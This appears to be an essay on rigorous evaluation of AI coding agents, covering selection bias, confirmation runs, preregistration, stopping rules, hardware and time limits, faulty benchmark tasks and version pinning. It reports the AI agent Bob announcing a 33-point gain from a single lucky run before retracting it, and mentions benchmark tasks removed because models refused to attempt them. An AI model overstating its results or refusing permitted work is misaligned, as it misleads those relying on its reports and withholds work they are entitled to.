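The experiment contains two accidental repeats. "Make no mistakes" was in effect a second default, and the property-based testing prompt was in effect a second Proptest condition, because every agent chose that library. Both Proptest conditions finished in the top three, which would happen to a given pair only 0.7% of the time if all 30 conditions were equally good. The programmer noticed the pairing only afterwards, so the result is only a good reason to test Proptest again.

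The two defaults came sixth and ninth. By chance, a given pair would both reach the top nine about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that many of the other instructions did some harm. Judging from the logs, a plausible reason is that when the agent follows an instruction badly, it uses up effort that could have gone into the program.

The programmer also mentions that scores at the higher effort setting were closely correlated with those at a still higher one. That is probably the best evidence that instructions matter, because luck in one set of trials doesn't carry over to another. But medium effort gave quite different results. Auditing, for example, did best at the higher setting and below average at medium. Auditing could need a more careful agent, or one of the two scores could have been lucky. The programmer doesn't think there is enough evidence to tell.

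### Trials that never opened the skill

The logs are more useful for explaining a score. ECC is a popular collection of skills, and its skill for testing Rust programs scored almost as well as the default. But seven of the 160 agents given the skill never opened it, another nine opened it late and hardly used it, and all 16 wrote fully correct programs. Agents that read the skill earlier did worse on average. The programmer concludes that ECC should be scored only on the trials where it influenced the agent, which puts it below average.

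The pattern is worth knowing, but the new score isn't a fair comparison. The experimenter decided which trials had the skill available, but the agents decided when to open it, and that decision could depend on how the work was going. An agent that finds the task easy may never open the skill. The default arm presumably contains similar easy trials, but nobody can identify them because the agents in that arm had no skill to open.

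Suppose both arms had passed 80 of 160 trials, or 50%. Removing ECC's 16 successes leaves 64 of 144, or 44%. If the skill does nothing, the default arm has about 16 trials of the same kind, and removing those would also lower its score to 44%. Removing only ECC's therefore creates a 6-point gap even if the skill has no effect.

Comparing all 160 trials with the skill installed to all 160 default trials avoids this, and measures the effect of installing the skill. If an unopened skill has no effect, dividing the overall difference by the share of agents that opened the skill also estimates its average effect on those agents. For ECC, 153 of 160 agents (96%) opened the skill, so the two effects are almost the same, and a skill that scores about as well as the default overall can't have done much harm on average to the agents that read it. The correction matters more for the skill from the security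 company Trail of Bits, which only 108 of 160 agents opened. An overall difference of 5 points would mean a difference of 7.4 points among the agents that opened it.

The programmer was more cautious about a similar split in the auditing condition. The 42 agents that handed the audit to a separate agent did worse, possibly because they handed it off when they were already in trouble. Bob (2026) similarly warns in *How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct* that a piece of an agent's stored advice can look harmful because it only comes up in sessions that are already going badly. In *Leave-One-Out Analysis*, Bob concludes that measuring the effect of such advice requires withholding it at random.

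Logs are more reliable evidence when they explain a difference between complete arms. A skill for the testing library Hegel raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher setting. If cost varies by about 30% of the mean between trials, as in other studies of coding agents, even the smaller increase is nearly five standard errors. The logs show where much of the extra money went. The skill and its reference document add over 20,000 tokens, which the agent reread throughout the trial, and this alone raised costs by 16% to 18%. The skill also prescribed extra steps that didn't make the programs more correct.

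### Nine out of nine, then no difference

A much smaller experiment shows how quickly someone can find an explanation for a lucky result. Bob, an AI agent that Erik Bjäreholt developed with the agent software gptme, writes a blog about its own work. It has collected more than 130 "lessons", short pieces of advice based on earlier mistakes. In April 2026, Bob tested whether these lessons helped the model Claude Haiku 4.5 on a few programming scenarios, with one trial per scenario in each arm.

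| Experiment | Passed with lessons | Passed without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April, morning | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 |
| 7 April, evening | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | +33 |
| 8 April | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 0 |
| 8 April | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 0 |

Bob's *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help* reported the morning's result, that over 130 lessons had made no difference. Hours later, Bob (2026), in *Scale Matters*, announced an improvement of 33%. Passes had risen from six to nine, which is a gain of 33 percentage points, or 50 percent in relative terms. According to this second post, the morning's experiment had tested only five generic lessons, and a new feature now let the agent load the whole collection. The post concluded that a few lessons have no effect but a critical mass of them helps.

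The post also offered an explanation for the three scenarios that failed without lessons. Those trials took 22 to 32 seconds, while the successful ones took 41 to 83, so the model was supposedly rushing to an answer without lessons to slow it down. The post did mention, near the end, that each condition had run only once.

Bob (2026) withdrew the claim in *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* after the next day's repeats showed no difference. The original data hadn't supported it either, because only three scenarios had different results in the two arms. All three favoured the lessons, but three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time, so McNemar's paired test gives p = 0.25.

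Bob attributes the result to three unstable scenarios that behaved like coin tosses, as they had in earlier tests. This explains the result less well than the post suggests. If those three scenarios were coin tosses and the other six always passed, all three would favour the same arm in only 1 of 32 experiments. (McNemar's test gives a higher figure because it takes the three disagreements as given.) If instead each of the nine scenarios had the overall pass rate of 83%, a gap of at least three passes would occur in about 11% of experiments. The repeat runs are better evidence against the claim than either calculation.

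Averaging the three experiments on nine scenarios gives a gain of 11 points, which Bob rightly doesn't trust because the results vary too much. The average is also biased, because the first result is the reason the repeats were run. The two repeats alone give a gain of zero, though this is a rough estimate with only 18 trials per arm. Bob suggests at least ten repeats to detect an effect of 10% to 15%. Ten repeats would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 12 to 16 points on these nine scenarios, depending on how the failures are spread over them. Detecting a difference of 10 points would take 15 to 25 repeats.

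In May, Bob repeated the test with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 32 scenarios. Bob (2026) reports in *The 3% Problem* that 30 passed with lessons and 29 without. Two scenarios passed only with lessons and one passed only without them. Two to one is the most even split possible among three scenarios, so the result is consistent with chance and doesn't support the post's conclusion that lessons help on average.

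The times no longer fit the rushing explanation, either. In two scenarios, the trial with lessons was faster, but it passed in one and failed in the other. Bob did resist building a system to withhold lessons from scenarios where they seem to hurt, and decided to change a lesson's trigger words only after the same scenario got worse in at least three consecutive monthly runs.

### Fresh trials for the winner

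The simplest way to guard against picking a configuration that won by luck is a confirmation run. The team reruns one promising configuration and the default, and bases its claim only on the new trials. For the Zstd experiment, checking whether the winning skill raised the pass rate from 50% to 60% would again take 384 trials per arm, or 768 in total, which is 16% of the number of trials in the original experiment.

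A team can also split its existing trials, choosing the winner with one half and measuring it with the other. This removes the bias but leaves fewer trials for choosing. Hu and Tang used such a rule in loops where a model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions. With 16 questions, the loops that required confirmation ended 1.6 points worse than those that accepted any apparent improvement (standard error 1.2). Confirmation makes the reported gain less biased, but there is no reason to expect it to find a better prompt.

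Even a small test on unused questions makes the reported gain more accurate. When Hu and Tang scored the original and final instructions on 64 such questions, the reported gain was no longer biased on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An error of that size can still hide a real gain of a few points.

### Writing the comparison down first

Preregistration means recording the planned comparison before seeing any results. A useful record lists the two configurations, the measure, the number of trials and the smallest difference that would count. Readers can then tell a test of a prediction from a pattern found afterwards.

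*I benchmarked my own AI coding skill across 424 runs. It failed* (Hachiman, 2026) shows that this takes little effort. The skill required an agent to show the actual output of its commands before declaring a task finished. Hachiman saved six predictions in a version-control system, which dates each change, before running the 424 trials. With the skill, agents showed real output 30 times more often but made just as many false claims. An author without a written plan could easily have reported only the first result.

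Hu and Tang did the same on a larger scale. In a first round of experiments, with three repeats per setting, loops that used 16 questions for selection seemed to make one model worse at classifying bank customers' requests. They then registered five hypotheses and ran new loops with eight repeats each and fresh test questions. The loss shrank to 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, and four of the eight loops lost accuracy. Another hypothesis held up well. Final scores on the selection questions overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points when there were 16 selection questions, and by only 1 to 5 points when there were 256.

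### When to stop

A plan should also fix the number of trials, because stopping when the result looks good inflates false positives. Suppose two configurations are equally good, and a team tests for a difference after every batch of trials and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. With up to five equal batches, the team will get a false positive 14% of the time. This rises to 19% with up to ten batches and 25% with up to 20. Each test is another chance for random variation to bring p below 0.05, and the team stops before further trials can bring it back up.

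Adding trials after a disappointing result has the same effect. Hu and Tang planned four repeats of one comparison on two tasks, and got p-values of 0.12 and 0.69. They then added four more repeats, and the combined p-values were 0.010 and 0.033. They label these exploratory because they decided to add repeats after seeing the first results, and chose how to combine the two stages after seeing both. The extra data are still useful, but a reader can't treat the combined p-values as if the whole analysis had been planned in advance.

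Some tests let a team check the results as often as it likes. PACE, which Hu and Tang include in their comparison, works like a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Whenever exactly one of the two configurations passes a task, the team bets half of its current money on the new one, so the money grows by half if the new one passed and shrinks by half if it failed. If the configurations are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore accept the new configuration as soon as the money reaches 20. That takes at least eight wins, and Bob's three flipped scenarios would have raised the money to only 1.5³ ≈ 3.4.

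This guarantee holds for one candidate chosen in advance and tested on fresh tasks, but fails if the team first picks the best of several candidates on the same data. Betting half each time makes the test insensitive to small improvements. Over a long series, the money tends to grow only if the new configuration wins more than 63% of the tasks on which the two disagree. An improvement that wins 60% of them would probably never reach 20, so a team looking for small gains should bet less each time or fix the number of trials in advance.

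## Differences that more trials do not remove: hardware, services and faulty tasks

Running more trials reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct a test that favours one configuration. If that configuration runs on machines with more memory, it may score higher in every repeat.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) examines how much the machine affects scores. The company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the test system. Each task specifies how much processor capacity and memory its container (the isolated environment in which the agent works) should get. Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it used more than that, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed the limit briefly.

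The researchers then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model and harness under six settings, from this strict limit to no limit. The table shows three of these settings.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| As specified (strict) | 5.8% | |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | about +2 points (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

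According to Anthropic, raising the limit to about three times the specification mainly prevents crashes, while raising it further lets agents solve tasks in ways that a strict limit rules out. The crashes happen because a program's memory use can jump for a moment, which kills the container if the limit is strict. On one statistical task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory.

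Such examples are better evidence for the second mechanism than the averages are. A 2-point rise with a p-value of 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. The further rise of almost 4 points is only about 1.6 standard errors, so the data don't show that anything changes at three times the specification. Anthropic also reports that most tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. But errors fell by 3.7 points between the first two rows, so a 2-point gain is about what we would expect if half of the trials that no longer crashed had passed.

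The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points, with ten trials on each of 227 problems.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups are known to match. The first two entries on Terminal-Bench's 2.1 leaderboard, for example, are 0.3 points apart. The 3-point threshold is only a rule of thumb. Scores at the extreme settings differed by 6 points, so hardware could also explain a 5-point gap between unknown setups. On identical machines, a 2-point gap can be meaningful with enough trials.

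### Bias and random noise

Run-to-run noise raises the measured difference in some experiments and lowers it in others. A hardware advantage is a bias because it shifts the difference in the same direction every time. If two configurations are equally good but one runs on larger machines that add 3 points to its score, it will measure 3 points better on average, however many trials are run.

| Number of trials | Standard error (points) | Typical 95% interval | Chance of a significant difference |
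|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | −2.9 to +8.9 | 17% |
| 4 times as many | 1.5 | +0.1 to +5.9 | 52% |
| 36 times as many | 0.5 | +2.0 to +4.0 | over 99.9% |

The interval narrows around 3 points although the true difference is zero, so a larger experiment makes the wrong conclusion more certain. The typical total error, √(bias² + standard error²), falls only from 4.2 to 3.0 points because more trials shrink the standard error but not the bias.

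When both arms run on the same machines, any shift that affects them equally cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. The result still depends on which machines the team uses, because an agent that installs large libraries loses more under a tight limit than one that doesn't.

### Time limits

Time limits can matter even more than memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the Codex and Terminus-2 harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With GPT-5.4, Codex scored about 20 points higher under the standard limits, but most of the gap closed when agents could take up to 32 times as long. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was mainly speed rather than capability. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, and more trials under the standard limits would only have measured the larger gap more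 precisely.

Leaderboards therefore need the same limits for everyone. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the maintainers took down a top-scoring entry because its developer, OpenBlock Labs, had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks had a limit of five minutes. The developer reran the agent with the correct limits and it came first again, so the extra time had not been the reason for its lead.

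When a task has a time limit, the speed of the model service also affects the score, because an agent that receives text faster can take more steps before time runs out. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that providers of the same open-weight model differ in speed, maximum input length and error handling. Choosing among providers raised the average output speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% compared with its developer's own service.

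### Faulty tasks

Repeating a faulty task doesn't correct it either. Buchanan and colleagues audited the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28, even though people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release. Some tasks had more than one defect. In 16, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package, had changed (the Terminal-Bench (2026) announcement counts nine of these). In eight, the environment or its resource limits caused failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are also broken.

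The researchers released the repaired tasks as version 2.1 and compared 19 agents on both versions. The average pass rate rose from 15% or less to more than 50% on five tasks, mostly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. It fell on ten tasks, in some cases probably by chance. For one of these, a broken build had let wrong answers pass, and the repair lowered the rate from 53% to 37%.

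The average gain across the 28 repaired tasks was 13.5 points, which adds about 4 points to a score on the full benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the largest full-benchmark gain, 12.1 points, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Because it is the largest of 19 changes, the 12.1-point gain probably includes some luck.

The ranking stayed similar, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The formula is:

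rank correlation = 1 − 6S/(n³ − n)

Here n is the number of agents and S is the sum of their squared changes in rank. For 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 gives S = 48, so a typical agent moved by √(48/19) = 1.6 places. The correlation is high because the strongest and weakest agents are far apart, but it is little help in comparing agents with neighbouring ranks. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, for example, climbed three places.

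Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to find likely defects but left the decisions to people. Judging from the reported accuracy, the agents flagged 35 tasks, of which the maintainers repaired 20, and missed eight others that needed repair. A team with its own test suite can start with two easy checks from Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*. A known correct solution should pass each task, and an agent that does nothing should fail it.

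Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted Anthropic's approach to resources. The maintainers ran the tasks with ample time, processor capacity and memory, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that models refused to attempt.

For each new version, Terminal-Bench reruns the agents if their environment has changed, regrades their saved work if only the tests have changed, and otherwise reuses the old results. A team that edits its own tasks halfway through a comparison can follow the same rule, as long as it does so for both arms.

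### Alternating and randomising the arms

Conditions can also change during an experiment. Suppose a team compares two equally good configurations by running 20 trials one after another, ten for each configuration. The service is getting slower, so the chance of passing falls by 0.3 points from each trial to the next.

| Order of trials | How much worse B appears |
|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | 3.0 points |
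| A, B, A, B and so on | 0.3 points |
| A, B, B, A and so on | 0 points |

Real changes are rarely this steady, so it is safer to randomise. The team pairs a trial of A with a trial of B on the same task, runs them close together on the same type of machine, and tosses a coin to decide which goes first. Any change in conditions is then equally likely to hurt either arm, so the bias becomes random noise that more trials can average out. In cost comparisons, the coin toss also gives both arms the same chance of getting the discount for recently processed text.

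Anthropic recommends running public coding evaluations at several times and on several days, because trials on the same day share that day's conditions. If the difference between the arms varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points, a result from a single day has a standard error of at least 2 points, however many trials it includes. Averaging over four days reduces the day-to-day part of that error to 1 point.

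The team should also log errors separately for each arm. Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of trials from one analysis because the test system, not the agent, had failed. Longer trials are more likely to hit an outage, so if one arm loses more trials than the other, the remaining trials may no longer be comparable.

According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in its o3 and o4-mini evaluations because of infrastructure problems. If a model passed 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the 23 missing results.

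### Pinning versions and settings

Pinning means using one fixed version of every component throughout the comparison. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how an agent can change without it. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026 and reversed the change on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. From 16 to 20 April, the harness included an instruction to write less, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%.

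A team that relied on the default effort and tested its old prompt on 3 March and its new one on 5 March would have run the old prompt at high effort and the new one at medium. Setting the effort explicitly would have prevented this. Anthropic's tests did not reveal the harm from the third change before release, so a team can't assume it would notice such a change in its results.

Details of the test machine can also affect results. In Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), several models chose .NET on Windows but Python or Node.js on Linux for the same task. In another test, of which cloud provider an agent prefers, the file paths contained the user name "azureuser" and the agent chose Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft couldn't tell whether the name had influenced the choice. These are anecdotes without error bars, but the precautions are easy. A team can use neutral folder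 names and the same container image for both arms, and record the versions of the operating system, model, harness and tools with each result.

### What a hosted service leaves uncontrolled

A team can pin its own software, but not the provider's. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded the answers of Claude models in August and early September 2025, and the problem looked like normal variation at first.

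Services seem to change rarely enough that most short comparisons would not span a change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 years of combined tracking, or slightly more than one per model per year. At that rate, a week-long comparison has about a 2% chance of spanning a change. Their test sends the model a single letter and checks whether the probabilities of its first output token have shifted. It can detect changes too small to affect an agent's score, but it works only with services that return these probabilities.

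The evidence for regular daily or weekly swings is weaker. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They report that daily and weekly rhythms explain 20% of the variation in the ten-answer averages, with a swing of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. But single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a standard deviation of 0.082 even if the service never changed. The published spectrum seems to imply that the averages had a standard deviation of about 0.083, so chance could account for nearly all of their variation.

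In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), the average results of a GPT-4.1 agent were fairly stable over five days, though it responded faster at the weekend. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day but hasn't measured the effect. Alternating between the arms takes almost no extra effort, so a team doesn't need to establish whether timing affects results before doing it.

Randomised alternation works well for comparing two prompts on the same hosted model, because both arms are equally exposed to any fault. It works less well for comparing two models, because a fault may affect only one of them. In August 2025, a comparison of Claude with another company's model could have included the effect of the bugs, whatever the order of the trials. Such a comparison measures two services over a particular period, so the team should report the dates. A team has much more control if it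 runs open-weight models on its own machines, but the result may not apply to people who use those models through a hosted service.
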